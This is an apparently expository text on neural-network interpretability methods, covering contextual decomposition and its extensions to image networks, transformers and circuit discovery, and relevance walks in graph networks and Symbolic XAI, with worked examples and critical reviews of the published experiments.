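Under this setting, "good" gets both terms in the two-word model because it supplies the content g, and it scores 1 − 3 = −2. "Not" affects only the gate and scores 0. The phrase still scores −2, so the interaction is zero. CP-LRP gave the same scores when it held the attention factor fixed. The scores match because Jumelet and colleagues took the idea for this setting from an LRP rule for LSTMs that passes no relevance to the gates.

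So CD's −3 depends on a choice about how products are assigned. The original choice is suited to showing that "not" reverses "good", while the other is suited to tracing a verb's grammatical number back to its subject, because there the gate only passes on the subject's information. Neither is the correct decomposition of the network, since the output is the same under both.

Keeping the biases separate was useful in itself. Jumelet and colleagues examined an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. The subject contributed heavily when the model predicted a plural verb, but much less when it predicted a singular one. They conclude that the singular is a default built into the model's weights, and found a similar default for masculine pronouns. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) also extends CD and calls the treatment of products between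 β and γ fundamental to the method.

### The first experiments

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs that classified reviews as positive or negative. The first had an accuracy of 87.2% and was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews of 2 to 52 words with sentiment labels for both the reviews and the phrases in them. The second was trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews and had an error rate of 4.6%. Yelp reviews average 160 words, but to save computation the researchers tested CD only on texts of up to 40 words.

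Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with cell decomposition, integrated gradients, leave-one-out, and the gradient multiplied by the input. Leave-one-out can score a whole phrase by removing it. The other three methods score only individual words, so the researchers summed the words' scores to score each phrase.

After corresponding with the creators of integrated gradients, they used a sequence of full stops as the method's baseline and rescaled its scores within each review. They left out about 6% of the Yelp reviews because the results were still unusable.

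The first test compared each individual word's score with its coefficient in a logistic regression, a simpler model that gives every word one fixed weight. The table shows the correlations.

| Method | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0.560 | 0.490 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.520 | 0.758 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.471 | 0.724 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.358 | 0.510 |
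| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.375 |

CD ranked first on film reviews, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp. This shows that it scores single words reasonably well. It is weaker evidence that CD describes the LSTM correctly, because a logistic regression coefficient ignores context by design. A method that removes context from a word's score should resemble the coefficient more closely, whether or not the LSTM itself ignores the word's context.

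In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition (CD) gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp data for similar cases, in which a strongly positive or negative phrase of at most five words contains a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. CD's scores clearly separated the positive shorter phrases from the negative ones, whereas the other four methods gave both groups almost the same distribution of scores.

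They repeated the test with longer phrases from the film reviews. Each phrase made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label from the review as a whole. One review begins by praising an actress and then complains about her choice of roles. Only CD marked the first half as positive.

They measured the separation over all such phrases with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap in one direction between two cumulative distributions. A value of 1 means that every positive phrase scored above every negative phrase, and 0 means no separation in the right direction.

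| Method | How it scores a phrase | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | Decomposition for the phrase | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | Sum over words | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | Removal of the phrase | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | Sum over words | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | Sum over words | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases. This is consistent with the effect of summing word scores, since the sum includes a share of each interaction between the phrase and the rest of the review. But summing can't fully explain the result, because the summed gradient scores did slightly better than leave-one-out, which is not additive.

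The test also favours CD because the labels describe how a phrase reads on its own, so a score matches them best when it leaves out the rest of the review. Leave-one-out measures the effect of a phrase within the review, and a low result on this test does not show that it measured that effect badly.

The four alternatives did not include a build-up score, which was the natural competitor because it comes from running the LSTM on the phrase alone. We therefore can't tell from these results whether CD improves on that much simpler method. Jumelet and colleagues regret that LRP was missing too.

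The last quantitative test measured interactions directly, using negations. Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, using a list of 11 words such as "not", "never" and "lacks". Some of these phrases are positive overall, such as "isn't a bad film", and others are negative, such as "isn't very interesting". For each phrase, they computed the interaction between the negation and the part it negates by the same subtraction that gave −3 for "not good".

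With CD, the interactions for positive and negative phrases formed two clearly distinct groups. Both groups also lay towards the extremes of the range of interactions for all phrases of fewer than five words, so negation stood out from ordinary combinations of words. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero. The comparison could not include the three additive methods, because their interactions are zero by construction.

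This is better evidence for CD than the word correlations, because it tests what CD was designed to find. The overlap is a weakness of leave-one-out in this test. The reversed sign of occlusion interactions does not explain it, because reversing every sign would swap the two groups but leave them overlapping just as much.

β_T is a vector, which the final matrix W turns into a score. Murdoch and colleagues also used these vectors to compare phrases. They averaged the vectors for each word and each two-part interaction over the dataset, then looked for the nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging", while those of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails". They describe this evidence as anecdotal, and it covers only a few hand-picked examples.

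## Contextual decomposition in other networks, and trees of phrases

The original rules of contextual decomposition (CD) depend on the gates of an LSTM, which most networks lack. Singh and colleagues reformulated CD so that it needs only one rule for each type of layer. Their procedure, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), uses CD to search for the phrases and image patches worth showing to a reader.

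### A rule for each layer

CD first splits the input into β, which has the group's values and zeros elsewhere, and γ, which has everything else. Each layer then turns the pair into a new pair whose sum is the layer's usual output. After the last layer, β is the group's score for each class.

Fully connected and convolutional layers compute weighted sums and add a bias. The weights W apply to β and γ separately, and CD divides the bias b in proportion to the absolute size of the two results:

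βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

γᵢ = Wγᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wγᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the group and −1 from everything else, and has a bias of 2. The group gets three quarters of the bias, so β is 4.5 and γ is −0.5. They sum to 4, which equals 3 − 1 + 2.

For a ReLU, CD applies the function to β alone and assigns the rest of the output to γ:

βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

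γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image. CD finds the position with the largest value for the complete input and takes both β and γ from there.

Before settling on these rules, Singh and colleagues extended the LSTM rules directly, as Fréderic Godin and colleagues did independently in 2018, but the result performed badly on deep image classifiers. Dividing the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in parts of the image that should not matter. Singh and colleagues judged both improvements by eye from a few images, and the changes had little effect on their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits.

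### How the ReLU rule affects interactions

The earlier ReLU rule averaged over the orders of adding β and γ, as the LSTM version does for tanh. The choice between the two rules can decide whether CD finds any interaction at all. To see this, we can write the two-word model as a small ReLU network without biases:

f = 3 · ReLU(g − n) − 2 · ReLU(g)

The formula reproduces all four of the model's outputs. When both words are present, the first ReLU receives 1 from "good" and −1 from "not", and returns 0. Averaging over orders gives "good" a share of ½ and "not" −½. When we score each word separately, the new rule gives "good" ReLU(1) = 1 and "not" ReLU(−1) = 0. The second ReLU depends only on "good", so both rules treat it the same way.

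| Rule for ReLU | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over orders | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| β becomes ReLU(β) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

In this network, the averaging rule reproduces the Shapley values, and the interaction disappears. The new rule reproduces the build-up scores.

### When CD equals the build-up score

The match with build-up holds for every network that consists only of linear layers without biases and ReLUs. At the input, β is the group with zeros in place of everything else, which is exactly what the build-up method feeds to the network. A linear layer without a bias turns β into Wβ, and a ReLU turns it into ReLU(β). Both are what the network itself would compute if β were its only input. Repeating this argument layer by layer gives:

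β = v(S)

Such a network returns 0 for an input of zeros, so v(∅) = 0 and β also equals v(S) − v(∅), the build-up score with a zero baseline. The remainder γ equals v(D) − v(S), the occlusion score of everything outside the group.

The equality fails when the network has biases, because a build-up run adds the whole bias at every neuron, while CD gives the group only a share of it. That share depends on the surrounding words. A later section works out how this affects "not good".

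Max-pooling can also make β differ from the result of a build-up run. Suppose the group contributes 2 at one position and 1 at another, and the rest of the image contributes 0 and 3. The totals are 2 and 4, so the network keeps the second position and β is 1. In a build-up run, the network would receive only the group and keep the 2.

Singh and colleagues compared CD with build-up and occlusion inside VGG-16, a standard image classifier that has biases and max-pooling. The methods looked similar in the early layers and diverged later, as expected if small differences accumulate. Singh and colleagues thought CD's heat maps better identified the relevant parts of four images, but their quantitative experiments did not include build-up, so it remains unclear whether dividing the biases works better than running the network on the group alone.

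### Building a tree

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of adjacent words, too many to show to anyone. ACD selects some of them and arranges them in a tree, with single words at the bottom and the whole sentence at the top. It works as follows:

1. Compute the CD score of every word and put the words in a queue, with the score as the priority.
2. Take the groups with the highest priority from the queue and add them to the tree. A setting, 90 for text and 95 for images, controls how close to the top a group must be.
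3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word or pixel. Put each extended group in the queue, with its CD score minus the score of the group it came from as the priority.
4. Return to step 2.

For sentiment, ACD stops when it has selected all the words. For images, it stops after a fixed number of rounds and merges the remaining patches one at a time. To save computation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it starts from 14-by-14 blocks of pixels instead of single pixels.

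Singh and colleagues illustrate ACD with the phrase "not very good". In their figure, "very" strengthens "good", and "not" then reverses the result. We can follow the branch that begins with "good" using made-up scores for the class "positive", where "not" and "very" each score 0 on their own.

| Group | CD score | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 |
| "very good" | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| "not very good" | −2 | −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 |

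"Good" has the highest score, so ACD selects it first. Its only neighbour is "very", which gives the candidate "very good" with a priority of 0.5. This is the highest priority left in the queue, so ACD adds "very good" to the tree and creates the candidate "not very good". Adding "not" lowers the score by 3.5, so the complete phrase comes last. The scores in the tree, 1, 1.5 and −2, show how each added word changed the phrase's score.

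Singh and colleagues call the priority an interaction score, but they do not subtract the added word's own score when they calculate it. Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of both parts in their negation test. The two calculations agree in this example only because "very" and "not" score 0.

Suppose "funny" scores 2, "clever" scores 1.5, and "clever, funny" scores 3.5. The words do not interact, but extending "funny" to "clever, funny" has a priority of 1.5, three times that of extending "good" to "very good". ACD can therefore merge two words just because both are important. The priority also depends on which word is extended, since reaching "very good" from "very" would have a priority of 1.5 instead of 0.5. So a group's presence in the tree is not evidence that its words interact, and readers have to compute any interaction from the displayed scores.

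The tree-building procedure works with any method that can score a group. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced CD with occlusion.

### The experiments with ACD

The earlier hockey example, in which the score for "puck" stood out only after two patches merged, comes from an ACD tree for VGG-16. ACD had first marked the puck and a player's skates separately as evidence for that class. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network learned to treat skates as strong supporting evidence for pucks. They say this is reasonable on ImageNet but could be a problem elsewhere. Removing the skates from the photograph would have been a useful check on their conclusion.

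In another example, an LSTM with 86.2% accuracy on film reviews wrongly classified a review as positive, although ACD gave the right sign to both a positive phrase about the cast and a negative phrase about the film. The score became positive when ACD merged the two phrases, and Singh and colleagues infer that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between them. The positive sign alone does not establish an interaction, because a strongly positive phrase can outweigh a mildly negative one without any.

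They also averaged the scores of phrases over the validation data. The highest-scoring phrases, such as "a pretty amazing accomplishment", were all positive, and the lowest-scoring, such as "bleak and desperate", were all negative.

A user study compared ACD with ordinary CD, integrated gradients and occlusion. The participants were eleven graduate students at the researchers' own university who had taken a course in machine learning. In one task, they had to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of two predictions, one that only the first model got right and one that only the second did. The less accurate model was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled, which reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on film reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. In the other task, the students ranked the four methods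 by how much each helped them trust the model.

| Data | Identifying the better model | Ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | ACD significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not than CD | ACD significantly better than all three (p < 0.005) |
| MNIST | Methods performed similarly | Only the difference between ACD and occlusion was significant |
| ImageNet | ACD best, but not significantly (p from 0.07 to 0.15) | ACD significantly better than all three (p < 0.005) |

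On ImageNet, the students did better than guessing only with ACD. But each student answered only three questions per method and dataset, so each accuracy figure is based on 33 answers. The tree was not significantly better than plain CD for identifying the better model on any dataset. The results for trust are statistically stronger but less informative, because the students saw only correct predictions from the better model. They show that people found the trees convincing, but people can also find an inaccurate explanation convincing.

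The last experiment used adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Singh and colleagues ranked the pixels of MNIST images by when they joined the tree, then measured how well the rankings from before and after each attack correlated. They averaged over 100 random predictions for each attack and repeated the test with occlusion in place of CD.

The trees built with CD were much more stable. Across five kinds of attack, their average correlations ranged from 0.590 to 0.762, compared with 0.131 to 0.259 for the trees built with occlusion. Singh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the trees capture fundamental features of the image rather than spurious noise. But the noise did change the network's prediction, so an explanation that stays nearly the same may describe the digit well and still miss the reason for the new prediction. Stability is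 a clear advantage only if we want to know what the network detects in the digit, and less so if we want to know why the attack worked.

### Penalizing scores during training

Every step of CD is differentiable almost everywhere, so a training procedure can adjust a network's weights to change its scores. Rieger and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, describe the method and its results. The user chooses groups S and a target score for each, often zero, and training minimizes:

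prediction error + λ · Σ |β(S) − target(S)|

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalties on gradient-based scores require second derivatives, but CD computes its scores on the forward pass, so its penalty needs only first derivatives, which also saves memory.

In one test, the researchers coloured the MNIST digits so that each digit had its own colour in the training data, then inverted the colours in the test data. An ordinary network learned the colours instead of the shapes and got 0.2% of the test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. A single pixel carries colour but not shape, so they penalized the scores of individual pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, averaged over thirty runs, while two gradient-based penalties reached 0.2% and 10.0%.

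CDEP was thus the only penalty that helped, though its 31% accuracy is far below the roughly 98% that a simple network reaches on ordinary MNIST. The penalty applied to single pixels, so the test does not show whether penalizing the scores of larger groups would work.

### Scoring frequencies and topics

Units other than pixels and words are sometimes more useful. For example, a cosmologist may want to know which spatial frequencies in a map of the sky affected a prediction, and each frequency involves every pixel. Transformation importance (TRIM), also covered in the same 2021 review by Singh and colleagues, scores such units without retraining the network.

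Let T be an invertible transformation, such as the Fourier transform, and let s = T(x) be the transformed input. TRIM places the inverse transformation in front of the network f:

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s))

The new function gives the same predictions but takes frequencies as its inputs, so CD can score any group of frequencies. If T loses some information, TRIM adds the lost part back before running the network.

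In a simulation with 500 datasets, the correct class depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. A method failed if it did not give that frequency the highest score. TRIM with CD failed 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for DeepLift (another propagation method), 4.0% for SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values), and 4.2% for integrated gradients. Only one frequency mattered in each dataset, so the simulation tested the scores of single inputs, not of groups that interact.

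The researchers also applied TRIM to a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of how gravity bends light. The frequencies that mattered most to its estimates corresponded roughly to the size of galaxy clusters, which are known to be sensitive to that density. This suggests the network used real physical structure rather than an artefact of the simulation.

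Adaptive wavelet distillation, a related method from the review, uses TRIM scores as a training penalty. It learns short wave patterns, called wavelets, that describe a trained network's predictions with as few patterns as possible. On recordings of how cells take in material, a linear model built on six coefficients at each of five scales explained about 10% more of the variance than the original LSTM. Without the TRIM penalty, the linear model's R² was 0.231, slightly below the LSTM's 0.237.

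### Contextual decomposition for transformers

Transformers need a rule for attention. Besides the values V described earlier, an attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and a softmax turns the products of queries and keys into attention weights. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split queries, keys and values with the linear rule above, then compute β from the β parts alone:

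β(scores) = β(key)ᵀ β(query) / √d

β(weights) = softmax(β(scores))

β(output) = β(weights) · β(value)

Here d is the dimension of a key vector, and γ receives the remainder at each step. If "not" changes the attention weight on "good", that change goes to γ when we score "good", just as a change to a gate does in an LSTM.

Without biases, these three lines are what the head would compute if β were its only input, so the attention rule extends the equivalence with build-up. As in a build-up run, if a group contributes nothing to the attention scores, the softmax still returns equal weights, and the group gets credit for its values at those weights.

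Hsu and colleagues used this method, CD-T, to score components inside the network instead of words. They were looking for circuits, small sets of components responsible for a particular behaviour. For an attention head s, they set β to the difference between its activation and its average μ(s) over a reference dataset, and set γ to μ(s). They then propagated both parts to a later component t and measured the head's relevance by comparing their sizes:

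R(s, t) = ‖β(t)‖₁ / ‖γ(t)‖₁

The search starts at the output and selects the heads with the highest relevance. Those heads become the new targets, and the search continues backwards through the network. After each round, it discards heads whose removal improves the circuit's performance.

The ratio measures size but not direction, so a head that works against the correct answer can score as highly as one that supports it. Hsu and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because it let them find such opposing heads. For numerical stability, they may also set one part to zero and give the whole sum to the other when β and γ have opposite signs. In the earlier LSTM example, "good" had a β of 0.56 and a γ of −0.28. This adjustment would leave 0.28 in one part and zero in the other, so the scores would no longer show that the context opposed the word.

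The tests used three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. In the first, GPT-2 small had to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the second, the same model had to choose a later year. In the third, a four-layer transformer had to predict the next variable name in a description of Python code.

CD-T averaged a ROC AUC of 97%, where ROC AUC is the chance that a head from the manual circuit ranks above one from outside it. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, often took hours and was no more accurate. EAP, which uses gradients to approximate the effects of these removals, was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on two tasks.

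Hsu and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which compares the performance m of the circuit C with that of the full model M:

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Faithfulness is the build-up score of a group of heads divided by the build-up score of all the heads together, usually with average activations as the baseline. CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks, but the manual circuits did better than both at the same size.

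Hsu and colleagues test what share of random circuits their circuit beats, with a threshold of 80%. This doesn't measure how much more faithful the circuit is, although they describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones. A good average score also doesn't guarantee correct answers. On the Python task, their circuit averaged 3.235 against 3.661 for the full model, but it chose the right variable name in only 57% of the cases that the full model got right.

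They also say that CD-T needs no manually crafted examples. It does not compare pairs of sentences, but they computed the averages μ(s) from specially constructed datasets, such as sentences with random names. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for such datasets when analyzing ordinary text by averaging over real examples, with equal numbers from each class. It also replaced the unsigned ratio with a signed score, which at the output is β for the correct label minus the average β for the other labels.

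They applied the method to sentiment in Indonesian, using a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters, and found circuits of about 63 of the model's 512 heads. They then compared the circuit with other groups of heads of the same size, either keeping only the heads in a group active or removing only those heads.

| Group of heads | Accuracy retained when only the group is active | Relative drop in accuracy when the group is removed |
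|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Lowest scores | 39.1% | 3.9% |
| Scores near zero | 41.2% | 1.8% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% |

The two columns correspond to build-up and occlusion for groups of heads, and the circuit does clearly best on both. The scores of roughly 40% in the other rows may come mostly from guessing, because this measure does not subtract the accuracy of a model with every head removed.

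Nur'aini and colleagues then trained only the circuit's heads and the normalization layers on four related languages. Average accuracy was 54.4%, close to the 55.3% from training the whole model, and the model kept far more of its ability on other tasks. On topic classification, for example, it scored 69.3%, compared with 12.2% after training the whole model. But training random heads outside the circuit gave 53.6% on the new languages, and in a larger model it worked as well as training the circuit. The removal results support CD-T's choice of heads for the original task, but the training results show much less about that choice, since most of the benefit seems to come from training only a few heads, whichever they are.

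Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) also include CD-T in *CircuitKIT*, their general software for studying circuits. It is one of six search methods, out of thirteen, that they have tested on several families of language models. Their version approximates two features of current models, rotary position embeddings and gated feed-forward layers. Rotary embeddings encode word order by rotating queries and keys. Gated layers multiply two quantities computed from the same input, so the method again needs a rule for dividing products of β and γ.

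## Scoring a group by the paths that stay inside it

Contextual decomposition follows a phrase forward through the network and sets aside whatever mixes with the surrounding words. The same separation also works backward. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output back to the input, and its word scores are additive. Relevance reaches a word by many routes, some of which pass through the hidden-layer positions of other words. If we count only the routes that stay inside a phrase, the phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores.

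### Walks through a network

Thomas Schnake and colleagues introduced this idea for graph neural networks in 2021 and called it GNN-LRP. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Every layer holds one vector for each node. To compute the next layer, the network takes a weighted sum, for each node, of the vectors of that node and its neighbours, then applies the same small network to every sum.

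When LRP sends the output back through these layers, relevance passes through one node in each layer, and the sequence of nodes is called a walk. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, write the relevance of a walk as a product:

R(m₀, m₁, …, m_L) = T(m₀, m₁) · T(m₁, m₂) · … · r(m_L)

Here m₀ is the node at the input and m_L is the node in the last layer. The vector r(m_L) holds the relevance each neuron of m_L receives from the output. Each matrix T holds the fractions of relevance that LRP passes from one node's neurons to those of a node in the layer below. If no edge connects two nodes, the T between them is zero, so any walk that steps from one to the other has zero relevance. Summing the entries of the resulting vector gives one number for the walk.

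The relevances of all the walks sum to the model's output, provided that biases absorb none of it. The joint relevance of a group S is the sum over the walks that stay inside S in every layer:

R(S) = Σ R(m₀, …, m_L), where every node on the walk belongs to S

### The two words again

Suppose a network reads "not good" and has one hidden layer with a position for each word. Each walk then consists of an input word and a hidden position, so there are four walks. Their relevances are made up for this example.

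| Input word | Hidden position | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | "not" | 0 |
| "good" | "good" | 1 |
| "not" | "good" | −2 |
| "good" | "not" | −1 |

The four relevances sum to −2, the logit for the phrase. Ordinary LRP scores each word by summing the relevances of all walks that start there, wherever they go next, while joint relevance counts only the walks that stay inside the group.

| | "not" | "good" | Sum of the words | "not good" | Interaction |
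|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Joint relevance | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

Both rows use the same four numbers. Ordinary LRP is additive because every walk has exactly one starting word, so the phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores both count each walk once. Under joint relevance, the walks that cross between "not" and "good" count towards the phrase but not towards either word.

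This holds for any two groups A and B that share no members. Every walk inside their union either stays in A, stays in B, or visits both, so:

R(A and B together) = R(A) + R(B) + Σ R(walks inside the union that visit both)

The last term is the interaction. In the example, it is −2 − 1 = −3.

Xiong and colleagues show the benefit with a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. A nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) and the carbon ring next to it had a strong joint relevance, and laboratory studies had already linked this combination to mutations. Scores for single atoms can only divide the effect among carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, none of which makes a molecule mutagenic by itself.

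### Why the hidden layers need positions

Computing joint relevance requires knowing which word or node each hidden vector belongs to. Graph networks keep one vector per node in every layer, and transformers keep one per token. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) uses this correspondence to extend walks to transformers for text and images.

If a network instead merged all its words into a single vector right after the input, a walk would have no word positions after its starting word. It therefore couldn't leave its group, and the group's joint relevance would equal its additive score.

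BERT classifiers usually compute their output from a special token placed before the sentence, so every walk that carries relevance ends there. A phrase's joint relevance is therefore zero unless the group being scored includes this token.

After the first attention layer, the vector at "good" may already contain information about "not", so a position is not quite the same as a word. A walk records which positions the relevance passed through, which is only indirect evidence of what information the network used there.

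### Joint relevance is not a build-up score

In the example, joint relevance gave 0, 1 and −2, the same as the build-up scores of the two-word model. This need not happen. The following small network produces exactly the four walks in the table, where n and g are 1 if "not" and "good" are present:

f = −ReLU(2n − g) − ReLU(g)

The first ReLU is at the hidden position of "good" and the second is at the hidden position of "not". When both words are present, each ReLU returns 1 and contributes −1 to the output. The first ReLU's input is the sum of 2 from "not" and −1 from "good", so LRP divides its relevance of −1 into −2 for "not" and +1 for "good". The second ReLU's input comes only from "good", so LRP assigns all of its relevance of −1 to "good".

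We can compare joint relevance with the results of two ways of running this network on fewer words. A build-up run sets the missing word to zero but keeps its hidden position, while deleting the word also removes its hidden position.

| | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Build-up with a zero baseline | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Deleting the other word and its position | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

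Deletion is the closer comparison, because joint relevance also excludes the other word's hidden position, but the scores for "good" still differ. In the full prediction, "good" lowers the first ReLU from 2 to 1, which raises the output by 1, and its LRP score is +1. Without "not", "good" has nothing to lower. LRP computes its shares from the complete input, so the score for "good" includes an effect it has only next to "not", even though the walk never passes through "not".

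Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that in a nonlinear network, a walk's relevance may depend on more than the words it visits. They argue that treating it as depending only on those words is still a good approximation on average, and their word-removal tests, described below, give some support for this.

### Summing the walks without listing them

A group of five nodes in a network with seven layers has hundreds of thousands of walks, and the number grows exponentially with depth. Xiong and colleagues avoid listing them by using the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). Walks that share their later steps share those factors in the product, so we can add the relevance arriving at a node before passing it further back.

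In practice, this is LRP with a filter. At each layer, the method keeps the relevance at nodes inside the group and discards the rest:

r(m) = Σ T(m, m′) · r(m′), summed only over nodes m′ in S

To score "good" in the small network, we start with relevance −1 at each hidden position and discard the relevance at the hidden "not". The hidden "good" passes −2 back to "not" and +1 to "good". We discard the −2, which leaves a score of 1. Xiong and colleagues derived their rule from sum-product message passing, an algorithm that adds up probabilities along a chain of random events in the same way.

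For a group of |S| nodes and L layers, the computation required falls from the order of |S|ᴸ to L·|S|². The measured times for groups of five nodes were as follows.

| Data and network | Listing all walks | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, 3 layers | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 5 layers | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 7 layers | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| MUTAG molecules, 3 layers | 4.2 s | 0.029 s |
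| Film-review sentences as graphs, 3 layers | 316 s | 0.030 s |

On a set of Reddit discussion graphs with a five-layer network, listing the walks failed because it ran out of memory or took more than six minutes. Message passing took 0.2 seconds and gave exact results. But each group still needs its own backward pass, and the method does not select which groups to score.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) addresses the related problem of finding the individual walks with the highest relevance. Its algorithm replaces the sums with maxima, keeping only the best continuation from each node. This works directly only when all the factors are positive, because two negative factors have a positive product. The algorithm therefore looks for the walk with the largest absolute relevance, then splits the remaining walks into separate sets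 and searches each for the next largest, until it has enough walks with positive relevance.

The search is exact for walks through single neurons. For walks through nodes, it has to approximate, because a node's relevance is a sum over many neurons and a maximum can't be moved inside that sum. The best neuron walk may not follow the best node walk, since many weak neuron walks can add up to a strong node walk.

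### Counting walks that step outside

Joint relevance excludes any walk that leaves the group even once. Xiong and colleagues (2022) also propose a less strict version that includes every walk that visits the group at least once. It multiplies the walk's relevance by a discount α, between 0 and 1, for each layer where the walk is outside the group.

| α | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Interaction |
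|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| ½ | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | +3 |

The rows of this table reproduce the build-up scores, Shapley values and occlusion scores of the two-word model. At α = 1, a group's score is the total relevance minus the joint relevance of everything outside the group, so it resembles an occlusion score in any network. The match with Shapley values at α = ½ holds only for walks with two steps. In a deeper network, a walk might pass through one word in three layers and the other in one, and the two words' discounted shares would no longer sum to the walk's full relevance.

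The best discount depended on the data. In one test, Xiong and colleagues used synthetic graphs of 25 nodes, in which a pattern of 5 nodes determined the class and the rest were random. A value of α near 0 recovered the pattern best, as they expected, because the nodes outside it contained no useful information.

They then added or removed nodes in order of relevance, on molecules and film reviews, and measured how the network's output changed. In these tests, α = 0 was not always best, even when the task was to find a group that supports the prediction by itself. Their method beat three alternatives in six of eight comparisons, but only when α was tuned for each method on the same comparison used to score it. They had no procedure for choosing α in advance.

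### Symbolic XAI

Symbolic XAI, the framework of Schnake and colleagues, separates the walks more finely. It sorts them by the exact set of words they visit and adds up each set:

μ(L) = Σ R(walks that visit every word in L and no others)

In the example, μ("not") = 0, μ("good") = 1 and μ("not", "good") = −3. Schnake and colleagues prove that these are the remainders of the Möbius transform, computed from joint relevances instead of model outputs. The framework can also use remainders computed by running the model on subsets of the input.

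A user then asks about combinations of words with logical queries. A word or group is present in a set L if L contains at least one of its members, and absent otherwise. "And" requires both conditions to hold. The relevance of a query is the optionally weighted sum of the μ terms that satisfy it.

| Query | Terms included | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "not" present | 0, −3 | −3 |
| "good" present | 1, −3 | −2 |
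| "not" present and "good" present | −3 | −3 |
| "good" present and "not" absent | 1 | 1 |
| "not" absent | 1 | 1 |

The table uses a weight of 1 for every term. Dividing each term by its number of words instead gives the words' Shapley values.

The sign of a conjunction needs attention. Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of two words together as the sum of the parts minus the group:

relevance(A and B) = relevance(A) + relevance(B) − relevance(A or B or both)

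With the presence scores from the table, this gives −3 − 2 − (−2) = −3. Presence scores behave like occlusion scores, so the usual subtraction would flip the sign and give +3. Applying the formula to joint relevances instead would give 0 + 1 − (−2) = +3, which has the wrong sign.

A BERT model classified "That was not bad" as positive. Ordinary LRP gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". Symbolic XAI gave a high score to the two words together and a low score to each word without the other. So the model was relying on the combination, which the LRP scores did not show.

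### Testing the queries

Schnake and colleagues compared two queries for phrases against labels from human readers. The first requires the phrase to be present and everything else absent, which gives the phrase's joint relevance. The second requires only that the phrase be present, so it also includes the phrase's interactions with its context.

Joint relevance matched human labels better on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where people had labelled each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence. The score with context matched better on a set of longer film reviews, where people had marked the evidence while reading the whole text. This is good evidence that the two queries measure different things. Agreement with human labels can't establish which score is correct, because the score that matched better changed with the instructions to the labellers.

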